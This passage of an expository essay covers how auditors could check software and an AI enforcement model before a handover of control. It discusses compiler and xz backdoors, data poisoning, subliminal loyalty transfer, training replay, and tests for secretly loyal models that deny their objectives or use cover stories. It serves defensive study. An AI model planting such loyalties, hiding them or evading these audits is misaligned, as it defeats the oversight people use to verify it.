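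The builders also need to know about every version, because a project could show them version 12 and install an unpublished version for one night. A public release log prevents this if the lock chips accept only programs whose hashes appear in it. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who kept the earlier hash could detect the change. Twenty hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million releases.

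The log's operator might show one list to auditors and another to the data center. To prevent this, outside witnesses can sign the final hash, and the chips can require their signatures. The project could still log a malicious version, but doing so would leave a permanent record for auditors to examine. Remote attestation is meant to verify separately that the machines are running a logged version.

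### A backdoor that is in no source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler can hide a backdoor in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the old version to produce the new one. Thompson exploited this in three steps:

1. He altered a compiler's source so that the compiler would recognize the Unix login program and add a secret password to it.
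2. He added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both alterations again.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and put the clean source back.

Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another corrupted compiler. The login program would accept the secret password, although neither its source nor the compiler's contained it. If every builder starts with that compiler, all their hashes will match despite the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of source review can protect people from untrusted code, and warned that the same trick could work at lower levels, including inside a processor.

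David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a test for such compilers, which he explains in his *Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, the project supplies a compiler P and its source code *s*, and says that P compiled itself from *s*. The verifiers choose an unrelated compiler, T:

1. They compile *s* with T. The resulting compiler, Q, differs from P byte for byte, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
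2. They compile *s* again, this time with Q, and call the result R.
3. They check whether R and P are identical.

If P has not been tampered with, P and Q follow the same instructions when they compile *s*, so they produce the same file, and R is identical to P. If P contains Thompson's alterations, R will lack them and will differ from P. Wheeler proved formally that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one.

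The proof assumes that T can compile *s* and that the compiler *s* describes always gives the same output for the same input. It also assumes that nothing in T or the computers used in the test would alter the test's result, though an unrelated backdoor in T wouldn't invalidate it. Because the verifiers can choose T after the project has delivered P, the project would have to corrupt in advance every compiler they might pick. Rival governments could each run the test with their own choice of T.

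Passing the test shows only that the compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. The test is also weaker if the alternatives are too similar. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, got identical results on three Linux distributions, but Wheeler notes that all three used versions of GCC and shared other components.

Another approach is to start from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 the Guix project announced that it could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program, according to LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023). In *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), Janneke, one of the developers, describes the "trusting trust" attack as a symptom of being unable to build everything from source. Builders who use this method still have to trust the computer and operating system they start on.

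### What reviewers missed in xz Utils

The 2024 attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, did not require a corrupted compiler. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed its overworked volunteer maintainer to share control. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On Linux distributions where the remote login program loads the xz library, the backdoor would let the holder of a particular private key run commands on the machine.

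The attacker hid the malicious machine code in files presented as test data for the compressor, where reviewers expected meaningless bytes. The script that extracted it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where people normally read the code. Reproducible builds would not have helped people who started from that archive, because their builds would all have contained the same backdoor and had matching hashes. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script.

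Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the performance of other software. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to xz. The backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had slowed logins less. Freund published his findings on March 29, 2024, before the compromised versions had reached most stable Linux releases.

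Handover auditors should treat every file used in a build as code, including test data, and reject any that nobody can explain or regenerate. They should build from the repository they reviewed, not from a separate archive. Timing is also worth measuring, although an override that checks for one account name might add less than a millionth of a second.

### Proving a small program correct

Auditors who test a program can try only some of its inputs. A formal proof, which is a mathematical argument that a computer checks step by step, can cover all of them. For the gate program, the central statement might be:

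*For every account, operating mode and command, if the gate forwards the command, then the enforcement model has approved that command.*

If a maintenance mode lets one account skip the model, the statement is false and no valid proof of it exists. The same is true even if the exemption requires a 64-character password that no tester would guess.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behaved as its specification required. The project took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

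A proof also shows only that the code meets a given statement, and that statement can contain an exception. FTX could have produced a valid proof that its software liquidated every account below the limit "unless the account is flagged". The auditors, or the parties due to receive power, should therefore write the statement themselves from the handover terms. They also have to establish that every command to the main system must pass through the gate. The proof doesn't show that the enforcement model gives honest verdicts.

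Designers can make a proof easier by giving authority to as little code as possible. If only the gate can forward commands, a flaw in the software that draws charts for the operators matters much less. Several teams of people can also read a few thousand lines of code, but not the millions that AI agents may have written elsewhere in the project.

### Bounties, open development and AI reviewers

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It can bring in people the panel would never have thought to hire, but it can also produce more reports than reviewers can handle. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. For a handover, the project's own engineers are the people most likely to know about an override. A reward for them would have to compensate for a lost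 career and come with legal protection.

Publishing the code helps only if competent people read it. The June report from Reproducible Builds describes waves of malware uploaded to Arch Linux's user repository, where anyone can contribute. In every case that one developer examined, the malware arrived through a package from npm, another public collection, so an auditor who read only the Arch package would have missed it.

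AI reviewers have become very good at finding mistakes in code. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, fixed 12 security flaws, all found by the company AISLE with its AI system. Deliberate backdoors in compiled programs were harder to find. In a test published in February 2026 by the software company Quesma, the best model found 49% of them, and many models raised false alarms about clean programs. Stronger models have appeared since, so the 49% is probably out of date.

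An exemption may work as its programmer intended, so an AI reviewer that searches only for errors could approve it. The reviewer needs the handover terms and an instruction to report every departure from them. A project could also disguise an override as an ordinary mistake, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker take over the program. Auditors can't reliably tell whether such a flaw is deliberate, so they should require a fix either way. They should also use models from several developers, because the project might have trained its own model to overlook the backdoor.

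### Updates as overrides

Even perfect code offers little protection if the project can replace it. The right to update the code is itself an override, whatever its holder intends, so auditors should list everyone who has it. The list should also include anyone who can change settings, account permissions or the handover terms, and anyone who can reinstall an old version, since that could bring back a flaw that has since been fixed.

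Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that obscures where money came from, shows what giving up an update right can achieve and how a remaining one can fail. In May 2020 its developers gave up the administrator key to the pools, the programs that held users' deposits, and anyone could confirm this on the blockchain. The pools kept operating even after the US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022.

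People who held a voting token still controlled other parts of the service. In May 2023 an attacker proposed a change and said it used the same logic as an earlier, accepted proposal. But the code contained an extra function that let the attacker delete the approved program and put a different one at the same address. After the vote, the attacker made the swap and received 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. This gave the attacker control of the governance system, but not of the frozen pools. The attacker later proposed handing control back, and the proposal passed.

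The voters had approved a description and an address whose contents could change. In a handover, the signers should approve the hash of the exact program, after independent builders have reproduced it. The main ways to limit updates have different weaknesses:

| Rule | How it limits the project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen code | Nobody can install a new version | Nobody can repair a flaw, including one that works as an override |
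| Delayed updates | Auditors have time to examine a new version and object | An urgent repair has to wait, and the delay is useless if nobody can block the update |
| Several signatures | The project can't install a version alone | The project may deceive, pressure or bribe enough signers |

Freezing suits a small, proven gate program that has to work for a few months. A mechanism that may have to last ten years needs repairs, which the parties can allow by combining the other two rules. For example, an update might need signatures from seven of nine holders and then wait 30 days, during which any two holders could send it back for review. If the parties know the handover date, they can also ban updates in the 30 days before it. Without this ban, the project could time a malicious update to take effect the night before the handover.

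Emergency repairs are the hardest case, because a project can invent an emergency. A safer emergency power would stop the main system for everyone until the signers approved a repair. If it stopped only the handover, the project could use it to stay in control. The right to change the update rules needs at least as much protection as the updates themselves, since a project that could lower the number of required signatures from seven to one could then approve updates with a single signature.

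The same limits must apply to the enforcement model's weights, because replacing the weights can change the verdict even if the code stays the same. Auditors can't read weights the way they read source code, so they also need evidence of how the project produced them.

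## Checking how the enforcement model was trained

The exemption at FTX was a readable condition in a line of code, but a model's weights contain no such line. Many of the weights affect unrelated judgments, and nobody can yet read them and list everything the model will do. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the only way to audit a very large model is to check the procedure by confirming that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output. The record of how the project trained the enforcement model is therefore the nearest substitute for source code.

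At each training step, software shows the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this tens of thousands of times or more on a huge collection of text, which gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then uses far fewer examples to teach it a particular job, such as judging whether a council has taken office. The project could plant a backdoor in either phase.

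### What the record must contain

The data, code, settings, random numbers, software tools and hardware all help to determine the finished weights. Someone who has only some of these can't rebuild the model or confirm the project's account of it. Auditors of the enforcement model would need at least the following:

| Part of the record | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|
| All training data, in the order used | To look for poisoned examples and repeat the training |
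| Training code, tools and settings | To confirm that the software does nothing else, such as loading extra data |
| Random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random choices | To reproduce the starting weights and the order of the data |
| Checkpoints, which are saved states of the run | To restart the training partway through |
| Hashes of all of these, published as the run proceeds | To stop the project from rewriting the record later |

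As well as the weights, a checkpoint has to include the training software's running averages of recent adjustments, its place in the data and the state of its random number generator. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that omitting any of these can change how the training continues. If the project used reinforcement learning, the record also needs the tasks, the model's answers and their scores, because the model generates much of its own training data during training.

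A project that could write its training record after training could forge it. It might train a backdoored model in secret, then construct a history that begins with harmless data and ends at the same weights. In the crudest version, it would claim that the finished weights were the random starting weights. If the project has to give outsiders a hash of each checkpoint as soon as the checkpoint is saved, it can't revise earlier entries. But it could still prepare the whole forgery first and then publish the hashes on a believable schedule, which is one reason outsiders should help choose the random seed.

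### Reading the training data

Poisoned examples are training examples designed to plant a backdoor, and very few of them may be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This happened even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

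A handover backdoor might need a different number of poisoned examples, because gibberish is an easy response to learn and the models tested were much smaller than today's leading ones. But the team also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. A secret loyalty probably takes more examples, because the model has to pursue a goal in situations it has never seen. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, supposes that it would take at least 100 times as much data as a simple backdoor that costs about $30 to train, and still finds it plausible that an insider could do it without being caught.

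Auditors who read only a sample of the training data will probably miss 250 poisoned documents. Suppose the project trained on a billion documents and the auditors read a random million. Each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 are left out is 0.999 to the 250th power, or about 78%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditors would have to read about 12 million documents, and they would also have to recognize the poison.

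An AI could read all billion documents, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, the auditors would have to sort through 100,000 false alarms to find at most 250 real ones. Fine-tuning data is easier to check because several people can each read a set of 10,000 examples in full, so the parties should insist on a small set.

### Traits hidden in innocuous data

Even reading every training example may not reveal a hidden trait. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, researchers made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The transfer worked only if both models came from the same pretrained base model.

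Draganov and colleagues (2026) got around that limit with a method called Phantom Transfer. They told Google's Gemma 3 to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They then removed every overt reference to the country, but training on the answers still made other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, more favorable to it. Neither an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked nor another model that rewrote every answer prevented it.

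A model loyal to the project could similarly write dull, accurate examples about election law that make the enforcement model loyal too. Banerjee warns that auditors would not notice even with the full training logs, though it is less clear that such a complex trait can spread this way. Auditors should therefore check who or what wrote each example, as well as what it contains. They could exclude anything the project's models wrote and favor text that people published before the project existed.

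### Re-running parts of the training

Clean data in the training record offers no protection if the project also trained on documents it left out. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, which is any procedure a developer can use to convince a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's version, the developer hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier starts with a test that takes little compute. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so each checkpoint should show a jump in performance on the examples that the record places just before it. The paper's new tests, using 1% of the examples, took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. On GPT-2, a small language model, they exposed records that joined two different runs and records that claimed training that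 never happened.

This test can't reveal undisclosed data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. To find such data, the verifier has to repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results. But repeated runs on the hardware of the time gave slightly different weights, so the verifier had to tolerate small discrepancies. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their methods would miss small additions of data and small direct edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

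ReplayAudit, the system that Xia and colleagues designed for outsourced fine-tuning, requires an exact match instead:

1. Before training, the client who ordered the work commits to the data, and the client and the developer together commit to the starting model and the settings.
2. At every step, the developer records a hash that covers the batch of data, the resulting state and the previous step's hash.
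3. After the last step, the developer seals the record, and the auditor confirms receiving it.
4. A public source of random numbers then publishes a new one, which determines the steps to check.
5. For each of those steps, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training from there and compares the hashes.

In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers introduced three violations into a 100-step run. A simpler version of the audit picked ten steps at random and found a violation in the eighth one checked.

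The auditors' chance of catching tampering depends on how many steps the project altered. If it scattered 250 undisclosed documents over 250 steps, auditors who re-ran a random 1% of all steps would catch it about 92% of the time. If it packed them into a single step, that chance would fall to 1%. Souly and colleagues found that dense packing made poisoning less efficient, but the project could instead edit the weights directly, which takes only one step. Every later step would replay perfectly, because the software computed it correctly from the corrupted weights. Auditors should therefore re-run all of the enforcement model's fine-tuning, which is short enough to make this practical.

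Checking the steps that look most unusual can save effort, but not reliably. Xia and colleagues estimated that this would cut audit time by 49% or 67% if the developer had secretly raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. If the developer had skipped adjustments at ordinary-looking steps, the audit would take 38% longer than one that chose steps at random. A project that knew which signals the auditors watched would cheat at steps that looked ordinary.

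A perfect replay shows only that the project followed its record and used no data from outside it. In a handover, the project might supply the data itself, and if it committed to poisoned data at the start, the training would still replay without error. The auditors therefore also have to judge the recorded data.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip group them differently. Different types of chip may also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Each training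 step builds on the last, so tiny differences accumulate.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. They calculated with extra precision, rounded the intermediate results and shared some of the rounding decisions between machines. Their largest model had only 117 million weights. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a leading model with software that always adds numbers in the same order, with little loss of speed, and said this helps engineers find faults. But repeatability on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same result on another.

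In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made a whole pretraining run repeatable on different kinds of hardware. Their model has 1.6 billion weights and trained for 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 accelerators. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip or an Apple chip and should get the same hash. No single computer could feasibly repeat the whole run, but many auditors can each check a part. The training took about five times as long as it would have with standard optimized software.

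Rival governments could then check the project's work on chips from a manufacturer they trust. Another option, which takes less computation, is for everyone to use the same type of chip and software. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 13% to 50% with this approach on a model with 7 billion weights. But a flaw in the shared chip or software could corrupt both the training and the check.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

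Auditors have to see the data and the weights to replay training. With a zero-knowledge proof, the project can instead prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers. Anyone can check such a proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report times for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a single accelerator, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proofs for 1,000 steps would take just under three days.

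Proving a full training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says it takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, and notes that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step even for an image-recognition model. Instead, in its method, the developer commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Governments that aren't allowed to see the weights could rely on such a score, but it would not expose a backdoor unless the questions happened to include the trigger.

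### Drawing the random numbers together

A project that controls the randomness in training can try many seeds and keep one that suits it. It can also arrange harmless examples in an order that pushes the weights toward the values it wants. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that tampering with the random numbers alone can plant a backdoor.

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single character reshuffles everything. Their formula also includes a number the developer chooses from about 4.3 billion possible values, so a dishonest developer could still try many seeds. The OPEN-1B team simply used 42. In a handover, outsiders should contribute to the seed after the project has committed to its data and code.

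Suppose three parties need one random digit. Each chooses a digit in secret and publishes a commitment to it. They then reveal 7, 2 and 5, add them to get 14, and use the last digit, 4. If at least one of them chose at random, the others could not have controlled the result. Real seeds are much longer but are generated the same way. A party that sees the others' digits first might refuse to reveal its own, so the rules should count a refusal by the project as a failed audit. The project should also have to justify any run it abandons, because otherwise it could restart until it got a seed it liked. A fresh seed also prevents forgeries prepared in advance, because nobody can train a model from starting weights that do not yet exist.

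### Auditing an existing model or training a new one

If the project has already trained the enforcement model without these precautions, nobody can add them afterwards. Auditors can still read the data and re-run the steps, but they have to rely on a record that the project wrote alone and a seed that it chose. Training a new model under joint observation solves this problem. Outsiders would approve the data and code, help draw the seed, receive a hash at every step and repeat the steps on their own machines during the run. The lock chips would then accept only weights that match the final hash.

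The OPEN-1B run used about 32,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost less than $100,000 at $3 an hour. But it produced a small, weak model that nobody would trust to judge an election. If a capable model normally costs $200 million to train, five times that would be $1 billion, only 0.01% of the $10 trillion that control might be worth to the project. The delay could matter more, because a three-month run would take 15 months on the same number of chips. Observers from rival states would also learn how to train an advanced model. And if the parties saved money by training a much weaker model, the project's own AI might be able to deceive that model with forged evidence.

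As a compromise, the parties could take a public base model from an unconnected developer and fine-tune it together. They could read all the fine-tuning data and replay every fine-tuning step with a small fraction of the compute needed to replay full training. The base model would then be the weak point. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from pretraining survived later training on clean data in models with up to 4 billion weights. If the project supplied the base model, any backdoor in it could survive even flawless joint fine-tuning. The parties could reduce this risk by fine-tuning base models from two or three rival developers and having the auditors investigate any case where the models disagree.

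The project's AI tools carry a similar risk if they write training examples, score the enforcement model's answers or write the training code. Banerjee describes how a sufficiently capable AI system could plant its own secret loyalty in its successor, without necessarily implicating the person who benefits. If a tool poisoned the data before the parties committed to it, the training record would still be accurate and every step would replay correctly. Tools from unconnected developers are safer, as long as those developers did not train them on the output of the project's models, which may be hard to establish.

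## Testing the finished model for a concealed objective

Even a perfect training record can't rule out a loyalty that the project hid in innocuous data, and some models have no trustworthy record, so auditors also have to test the finished enforcement model. They would question it, simulate the handover with the project's interests at stake, compare its treatment of the project with its treatment of similar organizations, and then examine its internal calculations. The first three tests require only black-box access, meaning the ability to send the model inputs and read its answers. The last requires white-box access to the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

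Even for black-box tests, auditors should check the hash of a copy of the weights and then run it on their own machines. If they send their questions to the project's server, the project can answer with a different model.

### Questioning the model

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger measured how well questioning detects a secret loyalty. Their three main models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each would encourage users to commit violence or sabotage for the benefit of one politician, but only if the user showed extreme views and seemed to be a real user rather than a researcher. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

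The researchers then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five methods:

- asking the model directly whom it serves
- writing the start of its answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue
- writing the start of a private note in which the model plans its answer
- giving the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format
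- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They tried each method 30 times per model and level. The table gives the best result any method achieved on any of the three models.

| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2. Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3. As in 2, plus the conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
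| 4. As in 2, plus the politician's name | 17% |
| 5. The conditions and the name | 33% |

At level 3 the auditors knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty but still found nothing. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in 17% of tries, and every other combination of method and model did worse. At level 5 they were only confirming what they already knew. No method produced a false detection on the versions of the models that hadn't been trained to have the loyalty, but only because people checked every alarm. Across all the models, a third of the AI judge's alarms were false.

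Handover auditors would start near level 4, because the project is the obvious suspect. They can also guess that the handover itself activates the loyalty, which brings them closer to level 5. If a password activates it instead, they are back at level 4, where most methods failed.

Even after zero detections in 30 tries, a true rate just below 10% is also plausible. If a model revealed its loyalty in 10% of its answers to a set of prompts, the chance of 30 clean answers would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. Lamerton and Roger give a 95% interval of 0% to 11%. It takes about 300 clean answers to bring the upper limit down to 1%. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but the researchers used ten prompts three times each, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. It also applies only to prompts like the ones they tried. If the enforcement model favors the project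 only when its input contains "pending final review", questions without that phrase won't reveal the bias, however many are asked.

Auditors may learn more if they first train a copy of the model to be candid. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They gave both the original and the retrained model secret tasks, such as obtaining a user's email address while working as a tutor, with instructions to keep them confidential. The original model always denied having a secret task. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and wrongly confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100%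 of the details, depending on the task.

Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip. On three of the four tasks, the retrained model still confessed in as much detail as it did without the story. Cover stories worked better against another method, in which the researchers wrote the start of the answer for a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. That model revealed everything when it had no cover story, but gave the story in at least 97% of trials when it had one. A project could similarly train the enforcement model to explain suspicious verdicts as caution about unfinished recounts.

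The secret tasks in this experiment were part of the model's written instructions. The results might differ for a loyalty that the project trained into the weights, because a model can act on a disposition it cannot describe. Training for candor also has side effects. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the original GPT-4.1 followed the developer 72% of the time and the retrained model 61%. Auditors should therefore retrain only a copy and leave the enforcement model unchanged.

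### Simulating the handover

A disloyal model can deny having a concealed objective when questioned, but it is useful to the project only if it decides in the project's favor. Auditors can therefore test it by giving it realistic election files and checking its decisions.

Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model and looks for misconduct, to run 20 audits per model at each level of knowledge. At the first four levels, the loyal models scored close to the untrained ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of the loyal models' audits, depending on the model's size. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model, which had no secret loyalty, also looked loyal in 70% of its audits because it went along with extreme requests. Auditors who examined only the trained version would have found plenty of apparent evidence,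 but could not have told whether it came from a secret loyalty or from a general failure to refuse such requests.

A matched test helps separate the two. For the hypothetical data center, auditors could write 200 election files that are hard to judge. In one of them, seven of the nine council members have taken the oath, a recount in one district is unfinished, and the organization that holds the AI system asks for a 30-day delay. The auditors make two versions of each file, identical except that one names the project as the holder and the other names a rival developer. A fresh copy of the enforcement model reads each version and answers "transfer" or "wait".

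Suppose the two verdicts agree in 170 of the 200 pairs. In the other 30, the model lets the project keep control but not the rival 24 times, and does the opposite 6 times. If it had no preference, each of these 30 pairs would be like a coin toss, and at least 24 would favor the project in only 0.07% of such tests. General caution can't explain the imbalance, because a cautious model would answer "wait" about as often for the rival.

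The model could still have an honest reason for the difference, such as knowing that the rival has broken earlier promises. The auditors should therefore repeat the test with several other developers and with invented companies that have no reputation. They should also include files in which an early transfer would benefit the holder, since a model loyal to the holder should then favor speed. Adding comparisons makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%, so the auditors should repeat any suspicious comparison with new files.

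Lamerton and Roger tried a version of this with the 7-billion-weight model, replacing the politician's name with each of four others. At level 5, questioning produced signs of loyalty in 18% of tries for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also distinguished the right politician from the others on three of four measures. At level 4, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference. A matched test can confirm a specific suspicion, but it is much less useful to auditors who don't know which circumstances to simulate.

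Auditors could try every combination of suspect and circumstance. With 50 suspects, 100 circumstances and 20 simulations of each combination, this would take 100,000 simulations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities. The stakes of a handover could justify such a search, and the list of suspects is short, but nobody can list every circumstance.

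Three other models in the same experiment displayed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations that met its conditions, but 300 Petri audits elicited it only three times, all at level 5.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning these models. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and rated how concerning each conversation was. In the dataset where one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven received the worst rating, and five of those were actually poisoned. Where one in 32 was poisoned, three received the worst rating and one of them was poisoned. A single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But these datasets contained a high proportion of openly alarming examples, which a careful project would avoid.

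### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, held a game with a model that secretly exploited flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

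People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead, which let them run more than 11,000 investigations. They built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviors into four models, using different training methods. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviors.

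The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper AI that writes many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
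| A helper AI that sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper AI that writes the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without a helper AI, the three most successful methods did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often neglected them. For example, in two-thirds of the runs where it could have given the model plain text to continue, it never did. Other tools misled it. Models with activations altered to make them more honest often admitted to misconduct they had never shown, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. Sometimes it had the right evidence but didn't understand it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool's output pointed to competitive programming problems,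 but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Outside auditors don't know which group an enforcement model resembles, and a cheating project would choose the training method that makes detection hardest.

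An investigator stronger than this benchmark's AI would probably find more, and handover auditors already know which kind of misbehavior they mainly suspect, whereas the AI had to consider every kind. But a panel can't make ten different accusations and count its audit a success if one is right. The project could also hide an objective more carefully than researchers who had to build 56 models.

### Examining the internals

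A probe is a simple formula that distinguishes one kind of activation from another. Researchers can build one, for example, by recording a model's activations while it behaves normally and while it misbehaves, then looking for a consistent difference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The method worked even when researchers built the probe from general questions that did not include the trigger.

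This kind of probe reacts to a trigger already in the input, so it would be most useful as a monitor during the real handover. Like any other emergency stop, an alarm should halt the main system for everyone, not just the handover. A project that knew about the probe might train the model to evade it, so auditors should choose their probes after the project has committed to the weights.

Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself and doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. It relies on three properties of backdoored models:

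- They tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting them with the special markers of their chat format can make them repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger.
- The trigger changes how they process an input. They attend to it almost independently of the surrounding text, and their output becomes unusually predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger may leave only one.
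- An incomplete trigger often works too, so auditors don't have to guess the exact phrase.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorized, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they show these effects. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have.

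Microsoft's scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, so it suits a backdoor that makes the model answer "the council has not taken office" whenever it reads "pending final review". It is less suited to detecting a hidden loyalty that leads the model to give a new, plausible reason for delay each time. It may also miss a trigger if the project trained the model to ignore similar phrases.

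Another method may suggest phrases related to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor could have used them to narrow the search. In a handover audit, suggestions about reviews and recounts would justify testing thousands of similar phrases. If none of those set off a backdoor, the auditors would still have only a suspicion. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors escape every practical test.

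### Telling a test from the real handover

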